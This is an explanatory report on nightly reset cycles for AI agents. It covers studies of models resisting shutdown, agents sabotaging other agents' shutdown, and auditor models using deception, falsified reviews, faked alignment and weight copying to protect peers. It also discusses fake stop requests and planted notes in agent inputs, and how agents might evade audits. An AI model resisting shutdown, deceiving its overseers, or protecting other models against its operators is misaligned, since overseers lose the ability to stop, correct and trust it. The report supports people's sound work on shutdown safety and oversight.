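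Researchers disagree about what caused the resistance. The models had orders to solve the problems, so they may have put the task first without any wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this by clarifying the instructions for three leading models. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared entirely when the models were told to comply by continuing to call the command for the next task. It also disappeared when they were told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more, so the result fits task focus much better than self-preservation.

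The company's scheduled shutdown fails whether an agent disables the stop script to survive or to close one more ticket. The motive does affect the remedy, because clear instructions can correct a misplaced priority but may only warn an agent that wants to survive. Thorstad also notes that Palisade's evidence comes from a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a general problem.

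### Stop requests in the middle of recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the record off at some point, insert a request to stop, and let a model respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a controller to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether it comes from the trusted operator. Proposing more work on the task also counts as failing to stop.

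The experiment used 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request to stop, at ten positions in each record, gave 63,000 trials. The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of the SWE-bench trials, 3.6 percent of the Terminal-Bench trials and 1.4 percent of the SWE-chat trials.

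The researchers also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without the signature check. In another test, they hid 32 fake stop requests, which the agent should not have obeyed, in data it read during Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, developer sessions, with check | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with check | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
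|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it had no way to check them, but it ignored none of the same kind when it could check. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion of a message the agent can't verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but almost anyone who could put text in its context could stop it. If the billing company announces its nightly stop as plain text, its agent may ignore the real announcement or obey a fake one.

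In the developer sessions, 60.8 percent of the failures to stop came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some of these failures look like confusion. In 18.5 percent of the explained failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In other cases, the model put its work first. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Another request came with a warning that the model's token budget was nearly used up, and Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to apply its fix quickly. An agent that knows when it will be stopped might well rush in the same way.

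One of the six wordings represented a scheduled shutdown, although the request came without advance notice. On Terminal-Bench it had the highest failure rate of the six, 6.4 percent, and models that failed to stop for it usually put the task first. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a record to 1.2 percent near the end, and models more often claimed they were nearly finished. This suggests that, as a precaution, the billing company could give the agent no new tickets in the last hour.

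At the average rate for developer sessions, an agent asked to stop every night would fail to comply about five times a year. The harness would block its tools, so these failures would do little damage by themselves. In the trials, too, the controller blocked further commands, and no model could tamper with the mechanism. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would get a perfect score. Their tests also cover only goals the models received in the task, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

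### Agents that protect other agents

A company may have one agent stop or audit another. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff dated 23 September 2026, reports tests of 17 models in groups of agents. Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent in control experiments. Explicitly banning the interference reduced it but did not end it.

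Palisade's results fit well with the explanation that models resist a shutdown because it would interrupt their task, but these agents had no task to interrupt. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers told them only to explore their environment, to rule out an unfinished task as the reason for the sabotage. However, the agents also had nothing else to do, and giving them an unrelated task almost completely stopped the interference.

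The results are fairly encouraging for a reset cycle. Sabotage was more common when a shutdown was harder to reverse, whereas the billing agent, which works through a queue of tickets, restarts after a nightly reset if it passes its audit. Sabotage fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine, but rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. It was lower when the agent to be stopped was a stranger, so if the company wants an agent to carry out the nightly stop, it should choose one that has never worked with the billing agent. It should also keep the actual controls in ordinary software.

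An AI auditor may also protect the agent it reviews. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models used deception, sabotage and data theft to keep other models running. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, lists the forms this took in the original study: putting errors into the review, disabling the shutdown mechanism, pretending to be aligned while people watch, and copying the other model's weights to another server. In the replication, some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also openly refused to shut down the other agent because they considered doing so unethical.

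If the reviewer openly refuses, the company at least knows that it has no audit, whereas a falsified report could let a faulty agent restart. The company could reduce the temptation to falsify by asking the reviewer to list rule violations without telling it that the list determines whether the other agent runs again.

### Many nights in a row

Each ShutdownMod trial contains one stop request, and Palisade's models faced one shutdown per run. A reset cycle stops the same agent hundreds of times, and the agent can learn about earlier stops from its notes. It could become more willing to stop after reading that its work has always continued the next morning. The notes could also record how long a reset takes and which processes it misses, much like the reset logs that agents kept during the Hugging Face incident.

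Researchers could test whether agents accept scheduled stops by running copies of an agent through thirty simulated nights, stopping half of them at a fixed time and half at a random time. Some copies would keep their memory store after each reset, and others would not. The researchers would count skipped tests, new background jobs and changes to the stop script in the half hour before each stop. If these became more frequent by the thirtieth night only in the copies that kept their memory store, the agent would probably be learning from its notes how to prepare for the reset.

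### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Several researchers have proposed ways to remove an agent's reason to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn from reward while people sometimes interrupt them. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a long job and 7 for a short one, and operators interrupt half of the long jobs, which then earn nothing. An agent that includes the interrupted jobs in its estimates will value long jobs at 5 points and switch to short ones, though nobody intended this. If its learning rule excludes the effect of interruptions, it will still value long jobs at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some standard algorithms already have this property and that others need only a small change.

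Stopping the billing agent each night does not train it, so the stop could encourage rushing only if the company later trains a model on the number of tickets each run closed. Runs that finished a ticket just before the two o'clock stop would score higher, so training would favour rushing. A scoring rule that does not depend on the stop could prevent this.

It would not remove anything the model had learned about shutdown from human writing. The agent could still reason during a run that it should finish a ticket before stopping. And if the agent took no account of interruptions, it would have no reason to write handoff notes, so the company would have to assign them as a separate task.

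### No preference about the length of a run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about agents that can influence an off button. Under several assumptions about how consistently an agent chooses, it will try to stop the button being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome it expects without a press. If it prefers the outcome it expects with a press, it will try to press the button itself. Thornley therefore proposes an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather collect five coins than three in a ten-minute run, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and a twenty-minute one.

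Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid games with a reward intended to produce this pattern. They measured an agent's neutrality by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible run lengths:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half of the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time. They separately measured how many coins the agent collected compared with the best possible result for each length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

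Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up useful work. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent would extend the run and collect ten, while a neutral agent would choose each length half of the time and collect 5.5 on average. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent can lose at most half of the coins, but with ten it could lose up to nine tenths.

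This problem mostly disappears if the agent cannot change the length of its run. When the billing company fixes the stop at two o'clock, every option ends at the same time, and the agent can choose the best one. The proposal is therefore better suited to a scheduled stop than Thorstad's objection suggests. If the agent could delay the stop, it would not prefer the longer run, but it might still use the delay, since a neutral agent chooses between lengths at random. It might also rush, because neutrality between lengths does not stop it from preferring a hurried fix to a careful handoff when both end at two.

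### A goal of being switched off

Conitzer considers making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one would be as strong as possible, while the inner one would be weak enough for any AI with worrying abilities to break out and reach a simple off switch just outside. For instance, an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could visit a particular page that shuts it down. An AI that could not reach the switch would do the useful work instead.

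Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerously capable AI. It rests on four assumptions:

- every dangerous ability is preceded by a weaker one that opens the inner sandbox,
- developers test an AI at that weaker level before building stronger ones,
- that AI presses the switch immediately,
- the developers then stop creating stronger AIs.

He considers these assumptions strong. The AI might delay its shutdown to prepare the world so that the shutdown cannot fail. Or training it to complete every objective might lead it to finish the secondary goal first, perhaps making major changes along the way.

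Conitzer doubts the value of the switch if people respond to a shutdown by turning the AI back on and making the switch harder to reach. A reset cycle turns the agent back on every morning. If the billing agent only wanted to be off at some point, the nightly stop would satisfy that goal without any work, so the company could no longer offer shutdown as a reward for good work. If the agent wanted to stay off, it would have a reason to prevent the restart. It might deliberately fail the audit, for example by deleting customer records where the reviewer could not miss it.

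### A promise to restore the agent

A forum proposal, *The AI Shutdown Problem Solution through Commitment to Archiving and Periodic Restoration*, would have people publicly promise never to shut an AI down permanently. They would archive its data and periodically run it again on smaller machines, with longer and longer pauses between runs. If this continued forever, the AI's total running time would be infinite. The proposal concludes that archiving leaves the AI's expected utility unchanged and so reduces its resistance to being shut down.

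This fails if the agent values later results less than earlier ones. Suppose it earns one point for each day it runs and values each day at γ times the day before, with γ below 1. A pause of D days multiplies the value of its future by γᴰ. At γ = 0.99, a pause of 100 days reduces that value by 63 percent. If people ran it only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its whole future would be worth about 6 points, compared with 99 if it ran every day. It would still run for infinitely many days, but nearly all of them would be too far ahead to add much value.

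A patient agent with γ = 1 might accept the offer if it compares only totals, since both totals are infinite. It would object if it cared about its average output, because under the same timetable it would run on only 11 of the first 1,024 days.

An agent with a deadline has an even simpler reason to refuse a shutdown. If the billing agent must correct the invoices before they go out on Friday, restoring it the following month is too late for that task. The proposal lists time-sensitive tasks as a possible exception, and most commercial work is time-sensitive to some degree.

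On these terms, a nightly reset is much easier for an agent to accept than a long archive. At γ = 0.99, a half-hour pause reduces the agent's future value by about 0.02 percent, though the agent might still miss a deadline at half past two. The promise to restore it is also easier to believe. An AI may doubt that promise, according to the proposal, because people have little incentive to keep their word once the AI is off. The proposal's response is that people already preserve and restore past AIs. After 200 restarts, the billing agent's own notes would be better evidence that the promise is kept.

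In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not commit to keep running the models. A nightly reset doesn't delete the weights, so the commitment matters mainly when Anthropic retires a model.

An agent that cares about a particular project would want its notes and files back after a full state reset. The company could promise to restore everything it erased, but that would include any planted instruction or unauthorised plan. If the company promises to restore only what a reviewer has approved, an agent with nothing to hide has little reason to resist. An agent that expects the reviewer to cancel its project, however, gains nothing from the promise.

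## What resets cost and how often they pay

Every nightly reset creates work and delays for the billing company, even when nothing is wrong. The agent does no work for half an hour, so a support worker who needs it at ten past two has to wait. A reviewer has to carry out the audit. In the morning the agent has to work out where it left off, using handoff notes that can contain mistakes, and it may repeat tests it ran the evening before. If the stop came halfway through a change, the agent also has to work out which parts are finished.

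### Badly timed stops and faulty notes

Anthropic's engineers met this last problem when they had coding agents build software over many sessions, each of which began with an empty context. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of their work, describes agents that attempted too much at once, ran out of context partway through and left broken code with no explanation. In some later runs, agents saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes a remedy in which the agent uses the first run to set up a list of features, a progress file and version control. In each later run, it takes a small step and leaves the code in working order, so a stop between steps does little harm.

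Notes can leave out something the agent needs. *CompactionRL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to summarise their own work, says that omitting a file path or a failed command can make the next steps useless even if the model is otherwise capable. Notes can also add a rule that nothing in the agent's earlier work supports, a problem that *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines in handoff summaries. For example, the billing agent might ask an engineer whether it may edit the refund table, get no reply, and note that edits to the table are allowed. One of the paper's prompts guards against this by asking for the exact answer to every request for approval, or "none".

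### Audit labour

A thorough audit can take more work than the rest of a reset. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), each OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. If a reviewer needed one hour to check each agent workday, checking one researcher's agents would take 5.7 hours a day.

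Companies will want to give most of this work to other agents, but that takes preparation. When an engineer at Anthropic built an agent to check a coding agent's work, early versions found real problems but then rationalized approving the work anyway. The engineer had to read the checker's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. Even then, it missed some bugs in less obvious parts of the software.

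People may also have to design the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. A deep investigation by experts takes far more work than a nightly check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how fast its AI development was accelerating, a total of 44 weeks of expert work, though they were studying a whole company rather than one agent's run.

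### Restarting with notes or continuing from a summary

Even without a reset, an agent loses most of its history on a long task because its harness summarises the context, often well before it is full, as *Slipstream* describes. Measuring how much worse a reset is therefore requires comparing an agent that restarts with notes to one that continues from a summary.

Resetting an agent can be almost the same as summarizing its context and letting it continue. In *RECAP* (2026), a training method for long tasks, the harness prompts the model to write a handoff summary addressed to "another agent". The same model then continues with that summary, the original task and its most recent step. A reset cycle adds a stop when someone can check the notes and files before work resumes.

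Anthropic's engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it believed its context was nearly full, a habit the engineer calls "context anxiety". Summaries alone didn't stop this, so the harness restarted the agent with an empty context and structured notes. This worked, but it made the harness slower and more complicated, and used more tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, and the engineer replaced the resets with one continuous session with automatic summaries. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that each time a company changes models, it should test whether its resets still improve the work.

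In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much notes help an agent that takes over unfinished work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software tasks, for example after its first edit or first test result. At each point, they gave a new agent the same files and one of four amounts of information about the earlier work. The table shows the results when both agents used Qwen, an open model. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

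| What the new agent received | Median events | Median tokens read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and the full log | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Files and free-form notes | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Files and notes in a fixed form | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

Either kind of note removed nearly half of the events while keeping the first message fairly short. Across the three models that took over, that message was typically about 10,000 characters long with notes and 87,000 with the full log. The notes' effect on success was less certain. The gains for Qwen and a second model, Gemma, were small enough to be due to chance. A third model, Devstral, solved 34 percent of the tasks from files alone and 44 to 45 percent with notes.

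These success rates overstate the agents' ability, because in 61 of the 181 cases the earlier agent had already solved the problem and the new one only had to avoid spoiling the solution. In the 110 cases that still needed ordinary completion, agents with only the files succeeded 14 to 24 percent of the time, depending on the model. Notes slightly lowered Gemma's success rate in these cases. KC and Budathoki link this drop to notes that omit important evidence and agents that trust the notes too much, although they had told every agent to treat the notes as evidence and check the files before relying on them.

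*The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied handoffs between cheaper and more expensive models. When a cheaper GPT model took over without history, it needed twice as many further steps as with a summary. When the more expensive model took over with the raw history, each step cost 1.6 times as much as with a summary.

Measurements of how continuing from a summary affects cost differ widely. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), summaries cut the cost of coding tasks by 23 percent compared with keeping the full context, but gave the lowest success rate of the methods tested. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), rewriting an agent's memory raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. The difference probably comes from how often each harness summarises. The harness in the second study made an extra model call at every step to rewrite the memory, and some agents then kept checking results they already had.

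Failed summaries also create extra work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3 percent of full summaries fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history, repeated finished work and took 30 turns on average, up from 22.

These experiments suggest that restarting adds a modest amount of work if the notes are good and the agent would otherwise continue from a summary. If the company wipes the notes, the agent may need about twice as many steps to finish the interrupted task. None of the experiments compares nightly resets with continuous operation over several weeks.

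### The best interval

Suppose a reset costs C dollars and the company performs one every T hours. It then spends C/T dollars per hour on resets. Faults arise at an average rate of λ per hour, and each does L dollars of damage per hour until a reset clears it. A fault may arise at any moment between two resets, so it lasts T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is about

C/T + λLT/2.

This approximation holds when λT, the expected number of faults between two resets, is small. A longer interval lowers the first term but raises the second. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

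−C/T² + λL/2 = 0,

which gives

T = √(2C/(λL)).

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the company spends as much on resets as it loses to faults.

In this invented example, resetting the billing agent with a brief review costs $50, a fault arises once in 200 hours on average, and each fault causes $40 of damage per hour. The best interval between resets is then √500, or about 22 hours, close to the nightly routine. If a full audit raises the cost of a reset to $800, the best interval becomes about 89 hours, a little under four days.

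The table shows the hourly cost at other intervals.

| Interval | Resets at $50 each | Damage from faults | Total with brief review | Total with full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $8.33 | $0.60 | $8.93 | $133.93 |
| 12 hours | $4.17 | $1.20 | $5.37 | $67.87 |
| 24 hours | $2.08 | $2.40 | $4.48 | $35.73 |
| 48 hours | $1.04 | $4.80 | $5.84 | $21.47 |
| 96 hours | $0.52 | $9.60 | $10.12 | $17.93 |
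| 168 hours | $0.30 | $16.80 | $17.10 | $21.56 |

The company doesn't have to hit the best interval exactly, because halving or doubling it raises the cost by only 25 percent. It can therefore delay a reset while the agent finishes a change. Waiting until hour 26 costs about 1 percent more than stopping at hour 22. The company would still need a fixed deadline, or an agent that always had a change in progress could postpone the reset forever.

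Suppose that three quarters of faults survive the reset, perhaps because they come from the weights. Only a quarter of λ then counts in the formula, and the best interval doubles from 22 to about 45 hours. A less effective reset should happen less often because each one achieves less for the same $50. The surviving faults keep doing damage however often the company resets, so it needs another remedy for them.

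Better notes lower the cost of a reset and so shorten the best interval between resets. If $20 of the $50 cost pays for the agent to find its place again and good notes halve that, a reset costs $40 and the best interval falls to 20 hours. Mistakes in the notes raise the cost. If one reset in 50 loses an instruction and the resulting error costs $400, each reset costs another $8 on average.

Monitoring reduces the value of scheduled resets because it ends some faults earlier. Suppose a monitor has the same chance of finding a fault in every hour and takes D hours on average to find one. Adding scheduled resets is then worthwhile only if D is greater than √(C/(λL)), ignoring the cost of responding to alarms. With the invented figures, this threshold is about 16 hours. If the monitor usually finds such faults within an hour, a reset that clears only the same faults costs more than it saves.

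With the full audit, λT is about 0.45, which is no longer very small. If an agent with two faults does no more damage than an agent with one, the exact best interval is about 106 hours instead of 89. For the $50 reset, the same correction adds only about an hour.

### The formula in computer engineering

Operators of large computers have long used the same formula to decide how often to save their work. A program that runs for weeks saves its state at regular checkpoints, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last one. In 1974 Young calculated the interval that loses the least time, √(2 × average time between failures × time to save). Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues give a simpler derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). Young's result is the reset formula with time in place of money and L equal to 1, since a crash destroys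 one hour of work for every hour since the last save. If saving takes six minutes and the machine fails once in 200 hours, the best interval is about 6.3 hours.

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) refines the formula by including downtime and recovery time, which change the result little when failures are rare. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) treats the formula as only a rough estimate because it assumes a constant failure rate, which operators may find hard to estimate. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) leaves open whether the formula holds for systems that return only some of their tasks to a saved state. A company that restarts its billing agent but lets the sub-agents continue would face a similar uncertainty about whether the formula applies.

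A checkpoint protects good work from a crash that everyone notices, whereas a reset discards a state that may contain a hidden fault. The closest match in this literature is the silent error, which corrupts a calculation without stopping it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula is still a good approximation for silent errors if the detection delay is short compared with the time between errors. Saxena and colleagues find that when detection is very slow, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. Slow detection also means that an operator has to keep older copies. If the billing company discovers a planted note after three days, the last two or three nightly copies of the memory store will contain it too.

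Software rejuvenation helps only if failures become more likely as a program runs. In the formula, the billing agent's faults arise at a constant rate, but resets still help because each one ends hidden faults that would otherwise continue. If faults become more likely during a run, the company should use a shorter interval than the formula gives.

*Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) found that, in simulations of tasks with deadlines, delays grew with the length of each restart. A scheduling method designed to limit these delays cut them by up to about 10 percent compared with two standard methods. Restarting at a quiet hour, such as two in the morning, may reduce delays more for the billing company, since hardly anyone needs its agent then.

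### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that damage grows with time, so it does not apply to sudden harm, such as the agent deleting the customer database. Shortening the interval from 24 hours to 12 would double what the company spends on resets and barely reduce this loss. Backups, fast alarms and limits on what the agent can delete would help more.

Faults that wait for a trigger also break the assumption. Suppose an attacker plants a note that tells the agent to change bank details on the last day of the quarter. One full state reset shortly before that day, to a copy from before the attack, would prevent the entire loss. But the damage per hour is zero until then, so a company that estimated L from experience would conclude that it hardly needs resets. If the trigger is in the weights, resets don't help, however frequent they are.

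The fault rate is hard to estimate because the faults that matter most here are the ones nobody notices. Suppose the company audits its agent for 90 nights and finds nothing. If the audit catches every fault, the company can be 95 percent confident that faults arise no more than once in 720 hours. If it catches only one fault in five, the company can be equally confident only that they arise no more than once in 144 hours. With a $50 reset and $40 of damage per hour, the best interval between resets is 42 hours at the first rate and 19 hours at the second. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the fault rate, so a rate five times as high shortens it by a factor of only about 2.2.

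The company can improve its estimate by occasionally auditing much more deeply than usual. Planting test violations would show how many the usual audit catches, but not how often real ones occur.

### How long agents take to finish a task

A reset interval should leave an agent enough time to do useful work. The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's 50 percent time horizon. In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure alone doesn't show that a 22-hour interval gives this model just enough time for its hardest tasks.

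However, the 16 hours are human working time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes the measure as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI runs, so an agent might finish a 16-hour human task in two hours, or spend all night on one that would take a person a morning.

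The figure is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such models, and had often estimated how long these take humans instead of measuring it. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as extracting hidden test answers.

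On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. Research at an AI company may be harder to delegate than bug fixing, so the billing agent could do better or worse than these figures.

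The agent's running time matters more than any of these estimates for setting a reset interval. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on a chat application. A reset every 22 hours would interrupt such a run at least once. In the web design experiments by Anthropic's engineer, full runs lasted up to four hours. A 22-hour reset schedule has about an 18 percent chance of interrupting a four-hour run that starts at a random time. The company can avoid most of these interruptions by not starting long jobs late in the evening.

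The billing company could measure this by recording how long its agent takes from the start of each ticket to a tested fix. If nearly all fixes take less than three hours, a nightly reset interrupts few of them. If some take three days, the company can divide them into smaller tickets or accept a handoff each night.

### Who pays, and what competition does

The company pays for resets, but much of the damage from faults may fall on other people. Suppose that customers who receive wrong invoices bear $30 of the $40 in hourly damage. A company that counts only its own $10 would reset the agent every 45 hours, although every 22 hours would be best for the company and its customers together. A contract that made the company compensate customers would give it a reason to reset the agent more often.

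Competition is more likely to reduce audits than to end resets. Stopping for half an hour a night takes up about 2 percent of the agent's time. Nightly resets at $50 each cost about $18,000 a year, while nightly full audits at $800 each would cost $292,000. A company under pressure from a cheaper rival could keep the nightly reset, which customers can easily understand, and save most of the money by shortening the audit.

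AI developers may find even short stops burdensome because their agents help build the next model. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress comes from using its own AI, though Anthropic withheld most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. These numbers indicate strong pressure to keep agents running, but they are not evidence that any developer has lengthened a reset interval because of it.

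Better models may affect the time between resets more than competition does. As models improve at long tasks, companies lose one reason to reset them, as happened to Anthropic's engineer with Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining reason is the damage from hidden faults, which a company may underestimate because it rarely finds the faults and other people suffer part of the damage.
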